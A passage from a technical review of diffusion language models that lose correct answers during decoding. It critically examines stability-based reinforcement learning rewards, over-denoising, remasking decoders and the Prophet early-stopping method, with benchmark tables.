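| The correct answer 29 times, then a wrong one 3 times | 0.31 |
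| Two answers, 16 times each | 0.69 |
| Four answers, 8 times each | 1.39 |

Temporal semantic entropy is only a rough measure of lost answers because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct or on the order in which they appear. A stable wrong answer scores the same as a stable right one. The third run in the table loses a correct answer just before the end, which is the kind of loss that voting can repair, but its entropy is lower than that of a run split evenly between two answers.

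Wang and colleagues found that questions the model finally answered correctly generally had lower entropy in their intermediate answers than the others. Entropy was also higher on the two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and Countdown, than on GSM8K and SVAMP. The association between low entropy and correctness is the basis for using stability as a reward.

### Training the model to keep its answer

Temporal consistency reinforcement is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. Each response receives a reward of −TSE, from which the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

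Suppose four responses have entropies of 0, 0.31, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average reward is −0.60, so their advantages are +0.60, +0.29, −0.10 and −0.79. Training then makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, without using the correct answer. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference version.

GRPO uses the probability that the model assigns to each response, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues followed *d1* and averaged estimates over several randomly masked copies of the prompt. Before GRPO training, they fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on s1K, a small collection of worked solutions. They skipped fine-tuning for LLaDA-1.5, where it often reduced accuracy. The baseline for LLaDA-8B in the training results is therefore the fine-tuned model, not the original.

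When correct answers are available, the method can combine stability with accuracy. It first converts the entropy to a confidence score, c = (log T − TSE)/log T, and then computes

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c)^2}}$$

A correct and completely stable response earns a reward of 2, and a wrong but completely stable one earns 1. In a 64-step run, even the least stable correct response earns about 1.2, so a correct response always earns more than a wrong one. But if all the responses to a question are wrong, the most stable one still receives a positive advantage.

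### Results of the training

The table gives LLaDA-8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over the three canvas lengths from Wang and colleagues' results.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 76.3 | 31.7 | 82.6 | 21.0 |
| Accuracy reward, as in *d1* | 77.4 | 35.8 | 87.5 | 36.1 |
| Stability reward, no labels | 77.1 | 34.4 | 87.3 | 45.7 |
| Both | 78.4 | 36.0 | 89.2 | 46.3 |

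On Countdown, the label-free reward raised accuracy by 24.7 points, compared with 15.1 for the accuracy reward. LLaDA-1.5 improved even more, from 21.1% to 53.0%. On each of the other benchmarks, the label-free reward gained less than the accuracy reward, adding 4.8 points on SVAMP, 2.7 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on GSM8K. Most of the MATH-500 gain came from the shortest canvas, and the gain at 256 positions was only 0.2 points.

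Following *d1*, Wang and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 training steps, from step 600 to step 8,000, and reported the best result. This gives each training run up to 75 chances at a high score, while the baseline has one. Small gains over the baseline, such as the 0.1 points on GSM8K at both 256 and 512 positions, are therefore hard to distinguish from luck in choosing the best checkpoint. The Countdown gain is far too large for such luck to explain.

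The label-free reward also kept its advantage on Countdown when Wang and colleagues trained one model on all four benchmarks together. It raised LLaDA-8B's Countdown accuracy by 15.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the accuracy reward. Its gain on GSM8K fell to 0.3 points.

### What the stability reward changes

Most of the Countdown gain from the stability reward can't come from preserving correct answers that the model used to lose. With 256 positions, the original LLaDA-8B had a correct answer in at least one draft for 27.7% of the puzzles, but its final accuracy after label-free training was 53.5%. The trained model must be solving many puzzles for which the original never produced a correct draft.

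It is less clear what the model learned instead. Responses became shorter after training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that shorter responses oscillate less, but they leave this to further study. Another possible factor is that an accuracy reward gives GRPO no training signal when every response in a group is wrong. At a success rate of 20%, six independent attempts all fail about a quarter of the time. A stability reward can still rank those attempts, which may help if unstable responses tend to have worse reasoning.

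On MATH-500, the trained model lost fewer correct answers, but it also produced fewer of them along the way. Each cell gives LLaDA-8B's final pass rate and ever-pass rate:

| Model | 128 positions | 256 positions | 512 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA-8B | 27.4 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 45.6 | 35.8 / 47.2 |
| After stability reward, no labels | 30.6 / 33.4 | 34.6 / 37.4 | 38.0 / 40.0 |
| After both rewards | 31.2 / 43.6 | 35.4 / 49.2 | 41.4 / 52.0 |

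At 256 positions, the gap between ever-pass rate and final accuracy is 2.8 points in the label-free model, down from 12.2 in the original model. Better final answers account for 1.2 points of the reduction, and a lower ever-pass rate accounts for the other 8.2. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because some correct intermediate answers no longer appear at all.

This comparison is uncertain for two reasons. Wang and colleagues do not report the ever-pass rate of the fine-tuned model that training started from, so the fine-tuning may have caused some of the drop. Some of the missing answers may also have been lucky guesses, which the model can lose without harm. Still, the model trained with both rewards started from the same fine-tuned model and reached an ever-pass rate of 49.2%. Its gap was 13.8 points, slightly larger than the original model's.

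Voting added little after either kind of training, with the largest average gain on any benchmark below one point. On Countdown at 256 positions, the model trained with both rewards had a final pass rate of 42.6% and an ever-pass rate of 68.0%, but voting reached only 42.7%. Correct answers appeared in the drafts, but they didn't last long enough or appear late enough to win the vote.

### Stable wrong answers and the Sudoku failure

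A stability reward can strengthen a wrong answer if the model gives it consistently. Several papers on label-free training for other language models describe the same risk. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) notes that rewards based on agreement depend on the assumption that consistent answers are more often correct. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself may reinforce its own errors, and propose using a separate model to score the responses. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) raises the concern specifically for rewards computed from a single response, as temporal semantic entropy is.

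How well stability separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the task. Ichihara and colleagues kept half of a response from LLaDA-8B, regenerated the rest, and measured how often the model repeated its answer. They used 256 positions and no blocks. On GSM8K, the model repeated 95% of its correct answers but only 28% of its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the figures were 98% and 88%. These results suggest that a reward for consistency would be much less informative on multiple-choice questions, although they measure stability under regeneration rather than agreement between drafts.

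Rewarding stable wrong answers had no consistent benefit when labels were available, so the stability part of the combined reward may not need to apply to them. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that gives zero for a wrong answer and c for a correct one. Averaged over the four benchmarks and three lengths, this version scored 63.3% with LLaDA-8B, compared with 62.5% for the standard combined reward. With LLaDA-1.5, it scored 62.8%, compared with 63.7% for the standard reward.

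Sudoku is the clearest failure. The table shows accuracy in percent for the fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and each method applied to it.

| Method | 128 positions | 256 positions | 512 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 12.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Voting across steps | 12.5 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Stability reward, no labels | 15.2 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy reward | 23.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Both rewards | 27.5 | 27.8 | 16.6 |

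At 512 positions, voting cut accuracy by about half and the label-free reward lowered it to 3.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of correct drafts. Averaged over all puzzles and steps, fewer than 5% of the drafts were correct, so the most consistent answer was usually wrong. At the two shorter lengths, the label-free reward raised accuracy by about three points and voting made little difference, so their description of both methods as reducing performance on Sudoku is too broad.

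Combining the stability and accuracy rewards worked better than rewarding accuracy alone at every length, by 10 points at 256 positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that stability provides finer distinctions than a right-or-wrong score.

### Rewards that compare a draft with the outcome

Later methods base rewards on unfinished responses but still use the correct answer to calculate them. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares how often the model succeeds when completing a partly filled canvas and when starting from an empty one. If the partial text makes a correct answer more likely, the steps that produced it earn extra reward. Only responses with above-average accuracy rewards in their group receive this extra reward, so a consistent wrong answer gains nothing. Xie and colleagues report better results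 than Wang and colleagues' method and other baselines on most of the benchmarks and lengths they tested.

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, use the intermediate answer more directly. They fill in all the remaining positions at once, grade that draft, and subtract its score from the score of the final response:

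$$A_t \approx r(\text{final response}) - r(\text{draft before step } t)$$

If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a step gets +1 when its draft was wrong and the final answer is right, −1 when its draft was right and the final answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. This penalizes lost answers without rewarding a model for repeating the same mistake, but unlike temporal semantic entropy, it requires labeled answers. Kunde and colleagues report the best results among reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models on nearly all of their coding, logic and math benchmarks.

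## Over-denoising: a second report of lost answers, and decoders that can revise

In the same month as Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues independently reported lost answers. They named the effect over-denoising and attributed it to a mismatch between how a masked diffusion model is trained and how it decodes. They proposed a training method to reduce the mismatch and a decoder that can remask committed tokens. Several later decoders also revise committed tokens. Such decoders can correct mistakes that standard decoding makes permanent, but they can also change correct tokens.

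### The second measurement

He et al. had LLaDA-8B-Instruct decode 512 positions as a single block in 256 steps. On MATH-500, 18.2% of final answers were correct, and another 9.8% of questions had a correct answer at some step but not at the end. On Countdown, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%.

At the same canvas length, Wang and colleagues found gaps of 11.4 and 4.7 points with block-by-block decoding, so the effect doesn't depend on blocks, although final accuracy does. When He and colleagues switched to blocks of 128, MATH-500 accuracy rose to 39.4% and Countdown accuracy fell to 20.7%. They suspect Countdown accuracy fell because its solutions are short. A solution that fits in the first of four blocks gets only a quarter of the denoising steps.

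They also found that stretches of correct drafts were typically short, and that a run often had several, separated by wrong drafts. In whole-canvas decoding, correct answers came in an early burst that faded quickly and rarely recovered. Block-by-block decoding spread them more evenly over the run but split them into more separate stretches. The early burst fits Xia and colleagues' runs, where most of the gap also opened early.

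Some of this pattern follows from how the runs were selected. The analysis covers runs that end with a wrong answer, so any correct drafts must disappear at some point. Lucky guesses would also produce short, scattered stretches of correct drafts.

### The training-inference mismatch

Training masks tokens at random, so the visible ones are scattered across the text. In decoding, the visible tokens are the ones the model was most confident about, and He et al. found that LLaDA tends to be most confident near the beginning and end of the masked stretch. In their example, with three quarters of the positions masked, random remasking leaves isolated symbols, while low-confidence remasking leaves recognizable pieces of a formula. The model therefore has to predict from patterns of visible tokens unlike those it trained on.

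Training also treats each canvas separately. The model learns to fill the gaps in that canvas, but the loss does not reward predictions for leading to a good result many steps later. He et al. argue that the model therefore never learns to develop a draft into a final answer, and that this is why later steps sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Random remasking usually gives lower accuracy, even though it reproduces the mask pattern of training. He et al. respond that it ignores the structure that builds up during decoding. Random remasking could still lose fewer answers while being less accurate overall, but they don't report how often it loses them.

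He and colleagues did find less over-denoising in Dream than in LLaDA. Dream started from Qwen2.5, which had already trained from left to right on 18 trillion tokens, about 30 times the amount of Dream's masked training. They think this makes Dream behave more like a left-to-right model and suffer less from the mismatch. In their whole-canvas runs, Dream mostly kept its predictions for the earliest masked positions first. *Lost in Diffusion* instead found that LLaDA worked mostly from left to right and Dream was more flexible, so the order may depend on the settings. The two models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the mismatch.

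The competing explanation is that the model loses the answer because its reasoning goes wrong. In the lemonade example, the decoder probably committed a wrong hourly cost, and the answer then changed to match it, which would be a reasonable result given a false statement on the canvas. He and colleagues' explanation is that the model can lose the answer even when every committed token is right, because the arrangement of tokens is unfamiliar. Both explanations could apply to the same run, since an unfamiliar canvas might have led the model to predict the wrong cost.

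Some experiments could separate them:

- For each lost answer, check the tokens that the decoder committed before the answer changed. If they contain no error, flawed reasoning can't be the cause.
- Where there is an error, correct that one token and repeat the pass. If the right answer returns, the error caused the loss.
- Give the model the same number of correct tokens in two arrangements, one random and one taken from a decoding run. If the answer is worse with the decoding arrangement, that supports the mismatch.

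Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report tests of this kind. Coquet, Pimentel and colleagues define a measure that could help, the "Mirror Gap", in *Measuring and Reducing Train--Inference Mismatch in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. The gap is the difference between the partly filled texts that arise in training and those the decoder produces at the same stage, and they estimate it with small classifiers that use the model's internal activations. If the mismatch causes over-denoising, the gap should be larger in runs that lose a correct answer than in runs that keep it.

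### MDPO: a reward at every step

Masked Diffusion Policy Optimization (MDPO) trains the model on its own decoding runs, in the confidence-guided order that the decoder will use later. A program grades the full draft at every step. Let $r_k$ be 1 if draft k has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. With the steps numbered from 1 to T, the score of step k is

$$s_k = r_k - r_{k-1} + \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} r_j$$

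The difference $r_k - r_{k-1}$ rewards an improvement over the previous draft, and the last term is the average reward of all later drafts. Suppose a run has five drafts, graded wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Draft 2 scores 1.33, draft 3 scores 0, and draft 4, where the answer is lost, scores −1. If the answer had stayed right to the end, the three scores would have been 2, 1 and 1.

He and colleagues generate eight runs per question. They compute the advantage at each step of a run by subtracting the group's average score at that step and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They usually train on only the eight steps per run with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Unlike Wang and colleagues' label-free stability reward, this method needs the correct answers, and a run that repeats one wrong answer throughout gets no reward for doing so.

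They trained only on questions that showed over-denoising, about 10% of the original data, and in most settings this worked better than training on all of it. The model gets no training signal when every run in a group fails, which rarely happens on questions whose answers flip between right and wrong. These questions are probably also near the limit of the model's ability, so filtering by difficulty alone might work about as well.

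### Running Confidence Remasking

The second method that He et al. propose, Running Confidence Remasking (RCR), needs no training. For each position, the decoder records the highest probability the model has given to any prediction there so far. At every step, it masks the positions where this value is lowest, even if they already hold a committed token.

Suppose the decoder commits a token at the first step with a probability of 0.55 because no other prediction is more certain. Standard low-confidence remasking keeps the token permanently, but RCR masks it again once enough other positions have reached a higher probability, so the model can predict that position again with more context.

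However, the record never goes down, so if the model commits a wrong number with a probability of 0.95 and the later text contradicts it, RCR will probably keep the number. The rule can reopen tokens that were uncertain when the model predicted them, but it doesn't check whether a token still fits. It can also remask a correct token if the model was uncertain about it.

The table gives the percentage accuracy that He and colleagues measured on the 512-position canvas. The first column of results is for the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Diffu-GRPO is the reinforcement learning method from *d1*, which they retrained with the same compute budget.

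| Benchmark and decoding | Steps | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Diffu-GRPO | RCR, no training | MDPO | MDPO and RCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, blocks of 128 | 64 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| | 128 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| | 256 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 40.2 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| MATH-500, whole canvas | 64 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 24.8 |
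| | 128 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| | 256 | 18.2 | 25.4 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Countdown, blocks of 128 | 64 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 9.4 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| | 128 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 35.9 | 15.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| | 256 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 40.1 | 26.6 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Countdown, whole canvas | 64 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| | 128 | 33.6 | 43.1 | 55.0 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
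| | 256 | 38.7 | 49.6 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 71.1 | 57.4 |

RCR alone helped in ten of the twelve settings. It made no difference on MATH-500 with the whole canvas and 128 steps, and it lowered Countdown accuracy by 3.6 points with blocks and 128 steps. Adding RCR to MDPO brought no further gain in five of the twelve settings, although He and colleagues write that the combination consistently does. The largest drop was on Countdown with the whole canvas and 256 steps, where accuracy fell from 71.1% with MDPO alone to 57.4% with both.

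MDPO's largest gains are on Countdown, where it averages 69.1% compared with 42.9% for diffu-GRPO. These gains are hard to attribute to keeping answers that the model used to lose, because the model did the task differently after training. It stopped writing out its reasoning and gave direct answers in fewer than ten steps.

The MATH-500 results also weaken the case for the mismatch. On the whole canvas with 256 steps, where He and colleagues measured the 9.8-point gap, MDPO raised accuracy from 18.2% to 26.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses random masks like the original training, reached 25.4%, so most of the improvement there didn't require training in the decoder's order. With blocks of 128 and few steps, MDPO had a clearer advantage over fine-tuning.

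### PRISM: a learned score for each token

A decoder that remasks tokens needs some way to find the wrong ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train the model to estimate this directly. Their method, PRISM, first appeared in October 2025. It defines the quality of a token as the probability that it is right given everything else on the canvas:

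$$g^i(y) = p(x^i = y^i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ masked})$$

Computing this with the original model would take a separate pass for every token. PRISM instead adds a small output layer that scores all the visible tokens in the same pass that predicts the masked ones. To train it, Kim and colleagues mask part of a text, let the model fill in a few of the gaps, and label each filled token by whether it matches the original. They prove that the best solution to this training problem is exactly the probability above, even if the model filling the gaps is imperfect.

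During decoding, PRISM remasks a preset number of tokens with the lowest scores. Because it computes the scores from the current canvas, it can catch a token that looked certain earlier but no longer fits, which RCR can't do. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, LLaDA-8B solved 42.7% with PRISM in 1,024 steps and 36.6% without remasking, a difference of ten problems. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, the gain at the same step count was only 0.4 percentage points. Kim and colleagues chose the best of several remasking amounts for each method on these benchmarks, so small differences don't mean much.

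PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors on HumanEval. It also broke at least one correct program by rewriting it in a form that fails when a list runs empty. Kim and colleagues give this as an example and don't count how often it happens. In another case, PRISM didn't fix a program that looped over single characters when it needed to read symbols of several characters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score for individual tokens can't fully capture errors in the overall reasoning. PRISM would therefore be less useful against lost answers that come from a flawed solution.

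### Remasking tokens that have become improbable

*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) uses a simpler test. After each step, the decoder checks the probability the model now gives each previously committed token, and masks the token again if that probability is below 0.7. The decoder can reopen each position at most three times and can remask no more than half of the eligible tokens in one step.

Yao tested this mainly on LLaDA2.1-mini, a later 16-billion-parameter model with a built-in editor that overwrites a token when the model assigns a high probability to a different one. The table compares several ways of correcting tokens on GSM8K, and its last column gives the number of passes through the model per generated token.

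| Correction method | Accuracy, % | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0.28 |
| Built-in editing | 89.5 | 0.26 |
| Replace improbable tokens immediately | 89.4 | 0.26 |
| Remask improbable tokens | 91.1 | 0.58 |
| Remask random tokens, many times | 91.3 | 2.88 |

Remasking worked better than immediate replacement with the same test, but took more than twice the computation. It probably worked better because a replacement immediately becomes part of the context, even if it is also wrong, while a mask lets the model choose the token after the surrounding text has settled. Random remasking did equally well but used about five times as many passes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model more chances to reconsider, while the probability test mainly reduces the computation needed.

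Yao found that, compared with built-in editing, remasking turned 56 wrong GSM8K answers into right ones and 35 right answers into wrong ones. It corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and lost only 3% of the right ones, but about nine in ten answers were already right, so the new errors offset well over half of the corrections. Some changes in both directions may only reflect the different paths that the two decoders take. Yao chose the settings on GSM8K, though the same settings improved results on 14 of the 16 other benchmarks.

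The improvement didn't carry over to the models in which researchers first found lost answers. Accuracy on GSM8K changed from 79.5% to 79.2% with Dream-7B and from 73.3% to 73.4% with LLaDA-8B-Base. Neither model was trained to correct its own text, and Yao concludes that remasking depends on such training.

Work on LLaDA2.1 also describes wrong answers that don't come from flawed reasoning. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes a case where the written arithmetic is correct but the final answer has lost its leading digit, and remasking restores it. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, reports similar mistakes in the last digit. The original editor had trained on random wrong tokens, which don't resemble the plausible mistakes a model makes itself. Training it on the model's own mistakes reduced these errors. This supports a version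 of the mismatch explanation in which the mismatch is in the content of the visible tokens rather than their arrangement.

### Letting every token compete at every step

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, go further and give committed tokens no protection. At each step, their decoder, D3IM, predicts the token at every position again, including the visible ones. It keeps the most confident predictions and masks everything else. A committed token can therefore stay, be masked again, or change directly into another token.

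On an unmodified LLaDA-8B-Instruct, this lowered GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% under standard decoding to 48.0%, with 64 steps and a canvas of 256 positions. In one run, the decoder made 274 changes, many of which switched the same positions between a word and a line break. It also erased digits.

Yu and colleagues traced the problem to what they call preservation bias. They had the model re-predict positions where it had confidently filled in a wrong token. It repeated the wrong token 70.1% of the time and predicted the right one only 9.2% of the time. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* similarly concludes that models trained in the standard way can't reliably tell wrong visible tokens from right ones. Every visible token is correct during training, so the model isn't trained to detect wrong ones.

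Yu and colleagues hypothesize that a wrong token can also become harder to remove. Later predictions would adapt to it, and because the model uses context on both sides, the adapted text could then make the wrong token look more plausible. This would explain how a single wrong number in the reasoning can survive and eventually change the answer.

Their remedy is a short training procedure called SCOPE. They mask part of a text, have the model predict the missing tokens, and insert the 30% of predictions it is most confident in, including any mistakes. They then train the model to recover the original tokens both at those positions and at the remaining masks. This takes 500 updates, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. Afterward, the model repeated its wrong tokens only 17.0% of the time and found the right token 50.2% of the time.

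| Model and decoder, 64 steps | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard decoding | 55.3 | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| Original, D3IM | 48.0 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| After SCOPE, standard decoding | 52.8 | 19.2 | 6.7 |
| After SCOPE, D3IM | 68.3 | 23.6 | 29.3 |

The training helps only when the decoder can revise. Under standard decoding, the trained model was no better on math and worse on code. Training on its own mistakes therefore didn't make the model noticeably better at working around them, and the benefit came from replacing them. On MBPP with 256 steps, however, the trained model with the revising decoder scored 36.6%, below the 39.2% of the original model with standard decoding.

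Revision sometimes helps without extra training. In the same tests, Tolerator, a decoder that fills the canvas and then revises it, reached 65.4% on GSM8K with the original LLaDA. In a test on 200 questions, D3IM also beat standard decoding with the original model, by 63.0% to 59.5%, when Yu and colleagues let it remask tokens but not overwrite them directly.

Yu and colleagues don't count how many right answers D3IM loses, and their measurements of wrong tokens don't show how often it changes right ones. The net gains on GSM8K after SCOPE show that D3IM then repairs more answers than it loses, while the drop without SCOPE shows that it loses more than it repairs with the original model.

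### Keeping the tokens that are right

Later work treats keeping correct tokens as a separate skill from fixing wrong ones. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) trains a model to do both, and results became markedly worse without the training on correct tokens. *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) studied uniform-state models, which start from random tokens instead of masks and can change any token at any step. Standard training did little to reward these models for keeping correct tokens. An added loss improved their accuracy on such tokens by 26.5 points on average without making them worse at revision.

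A model that can revise its tokens won't necessarily make useful changes. *Sumi* (2026) gave a uniform-state model up to seven extra rounds of passes after it had written its response. Between 58% and 100% of the extra steps overwrote at least one token, but the tokens mostly changed back. At most one answer in 30 was different at the end, and accuracy stayed the same.

Google's DiffusionGemma can revise tokens within a block, and this improves its accuracy. When *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* made each token permanent as soon as the decoder first accepted it, accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 91.5%. Freezing only the tokens accepted ahead of the leftmost unfinished position caused 81% of that loss, although these were also most of the tokens. *RES* (2026) ran a similar test on code and science questions and found that revision matters more when the decoder accepts tokens more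 freely to save time.

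## Prophet: stopping once the answer looks settled

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) were the third group to report early correct answers in August 2025, and they wanted to use them to save time. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, they argued that if the correct answer has already appeared halfway through decoding, many of the remaining steps are unnecessary. They called this early answer convergence. They built a decoder, Prophet, which stops once the model's answer looks certain and fills in the rest of the response in one step. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Diffusion Language Model Knows the Answer Before It Decodes*.

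On GSM8K, Prophet used 38% fewer steps than standard decoding without losing accuracy, but it relied on a cue that marks where the model should put its answer. When another group later tested Prophet without instructions about the answer format, it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 28 points for LLaDA and 69 points for Dream.

### When the correct answer first appears

Li and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with a canvas of 256 positions. At every step they checked the model's top prediction for each position and recorded when these predictions first matched the correct answer. They then repeated the test with the cue "Answer:" after the space for the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the correct answer had appeared by a given point.

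| Remasking rule | Block length | Cue | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | 32 | No | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Low-confidence | 32 | Yes | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Random | 256 | No | 88.5 | 97.2 |

With random remasking, the cue raised the 25% figure from 88.5% to 94.6%. On MMLU, the correct answer had appeared by the halfway point in up to 99% of samples.

Li and colleagues summarize these results as showing that up to 97% of GSM8K instances "can be decoded correctly using only half of the refinement steps", but the measurement supports a much weaker claim.

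### What the percentages leave out

The Prophet results include only samples whose final output contains the correct answer, so they leave out any run that has the correct answer halfway through and then loses it. They therefore can't show how often answers are lost, and they are compatible with the gaps that Wang and colleagues found between ever-pass and final pass rates.

The percentages also cover only correct samples, so they are smaller as a share of all questions. LLaDA's final accuracy in the main GSM8K test, with the cue, was 77.1%, so 75.8% of correct samples is about 58% of all questions. Without the cue, 24.2% of correct samples would be about 19% of all questions, assuming similar accuracy.

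The correct answer can also appear before it has settled. If the correct answer appears at step 40, disappears at step 60 and returns at step 230, this method records step 40. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes between the first match, the step after which the answer no longer changes, and the step at which the decoder commits it.

In *Commit Locally, Exit Globally*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured when LLaDA's answers stopped changing, whether they were right or wrong. The point by which 90% of runs had settled ranged from 4% of the way through decoding on short-answer questions to 96% on long reasoning problems.

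The difference between random and low-confidence remasking is hard to interpret because the block length changed too. The runs with random remasking denoised the whole canvas at once, while those with low-confidence remasking used blocks of 32 positions. Block length alone can have a large effect. Kim and Choi tested LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers questions about images, in runs of 64 steps. When they shortened the blocks from 128 positions to 8, the average step at which the answer settled rose from 6.4 to 53.8.

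Random remasking also produces some early matches automatically. On an open canvas, the decoder has about a 50% chance of committing a one-token answer in the first half of the run. Since the count includes only runs that end correctly, any answer committed by then must be correct. About half of the samples with one-token answers would therefore show a match by the midpoint even if the model's provisional predictions were never right. But with blocks of 32, the decoder has reached only the first half of the canvas by the midpoint, so it can't yet have committed an answer near the end.

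Random remasking was also less accurate than low-confidence remasking, at 63.8% versus 71.3% in a separate comparison on GSM8K by Li and colleagues. The 97.2% figure therefore comes from a decoder that few people would choose for this task. Lucky guesses probably inflate the MMLU figure as well, because the questions are multiple-choice.

The figures for low-confidence remasking are the most relevant to practical use. They show that correct answers often appear early with the cue but fairly rarely without it.

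### The answer cue

The cue is a short phrase, such as "The answer is", that Li and colleagues place near the end of the canvas before decoding starts. Masked positions for the reasoning come before it, and a few masked positions for the result come after it. The cue contains no information about the correct answer, and they used it for both Prophet and the standard decoder.

They attribute the cue's effect to the model's ability to predict in both directions. With the cue in place, the model can predict a number for a known position from the first step, instead of also having to determine where the answer will go and how to phrase it. In one GSM8K problem, the correct answer became the top prediction at step 119 without the cue and at step 88 with it.

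The increase from 7.9% to 59.7% at the quarter mark suggests that, without a cue, the model often has more trouble settling where to put the answer than finding it. But the cue may also encourage guesses, because the model has to predict something for the answer positions before it has written any reasoning. Some of those guesses will be correct, especially on easy problems.

*Thinking Inside the Mask*, also from August 2025, uses a similar layout. It reserves a section for the answer, keeps that section masked during the reasoning, and ends the reasoning when average confidence in the answer is high enough. Reserving a place for the answer can also lower accuracy if the decoder can fill it at any time. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that three diffusion models filled a one-token answer slot very early, and that delaying this improved accuracy.

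### How Prophet decides when to stop

Prophet works with an existing model and needs no training. It adds a check to each denoising step:

1. Before decoding, the user defines the answer region. For GSM8K it consists of the positions after the cue, for multiple-choice questions it is the position of the letter, and for programming problems it is the body of the function.
2. The model predicts every masked position as usual. For each position in the answer region, Prophet takes the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the two best tokens and subtracts the second from the first.
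3. It averages these gaps over the answer region.
4. If the average reaches a threshold, Prophet fills every remaining masked position with the model's top prediction and stops. Otherwise, the decoder commits tokens by its normal rule and continues.

In symbols, Prophet stops at the first step t where

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left(L^{(1)}_{t,i} - L^{(2)}_{t,i}\right) \ge \tau$$

Here A is the answer region, L⁽¹⁾ and L⁽²⁾ are the two highest logits at a position, and τ is the threshold. A logit gap of g means that the best token is e^g times as probable as the second best, so the thresholds can be written as odds:

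| Part of the run | Most benchmarks | GSM8K and GPQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 7.5 (1,800 to 1) | 8.0 (3,000 to 1) | 7.5 (1,800 to 1) |
| Middle third | 5.0 (148 to 1) | 5.0 (148 to 1) | 5.0 (148 to 1) |
| Last third | 2.5 (12 to 1) | 3.5 (33 to 1) | 4.5 (90 to 1) |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Li and colleagues say the method is robust without sensitive tuning for each task, although they used three sets of thresholds.

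The threshold starts high because early predictions are unreliable. Li and colleagues also justify lowering it on the grounds that stopping saves less computation later in the run, but that seems to be a reason not to lower it. The exact schedule doesn't seem to matter much, though. A threshold that fell steadily from 8.0 to 3.5 scored 77.4% on GSM8K in 154 steps on average, compared with 77.9% in 160 steps for the three-stage version.

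Averaging the gaps can hide an uncertain token. Suppose an answer region has three positions with gaps of 12, 11 and 1. The average is 8, which is enough to stop even in the first third of a GSM8K run, but the third position's top token is less than three times as likely as the runner-up. If the region is longer than the answer, confidently predicted end tokens could raise the average in the same way.

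Prophet also bases its decision to stop on the current step alone, so it can stop on an answer that has just changed if the gap is large enough.

When Prophet stops, it fills all the remaining positions at once, without an additional pass. On GSM8K, the standard decoder committed one token per step, and Prophet stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average, which left roughly 96 positions to fill. Many of these may have been end tokens, which are easy to predict together, but any ordinary words among them may not have fit together.

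### The bolts of fiber

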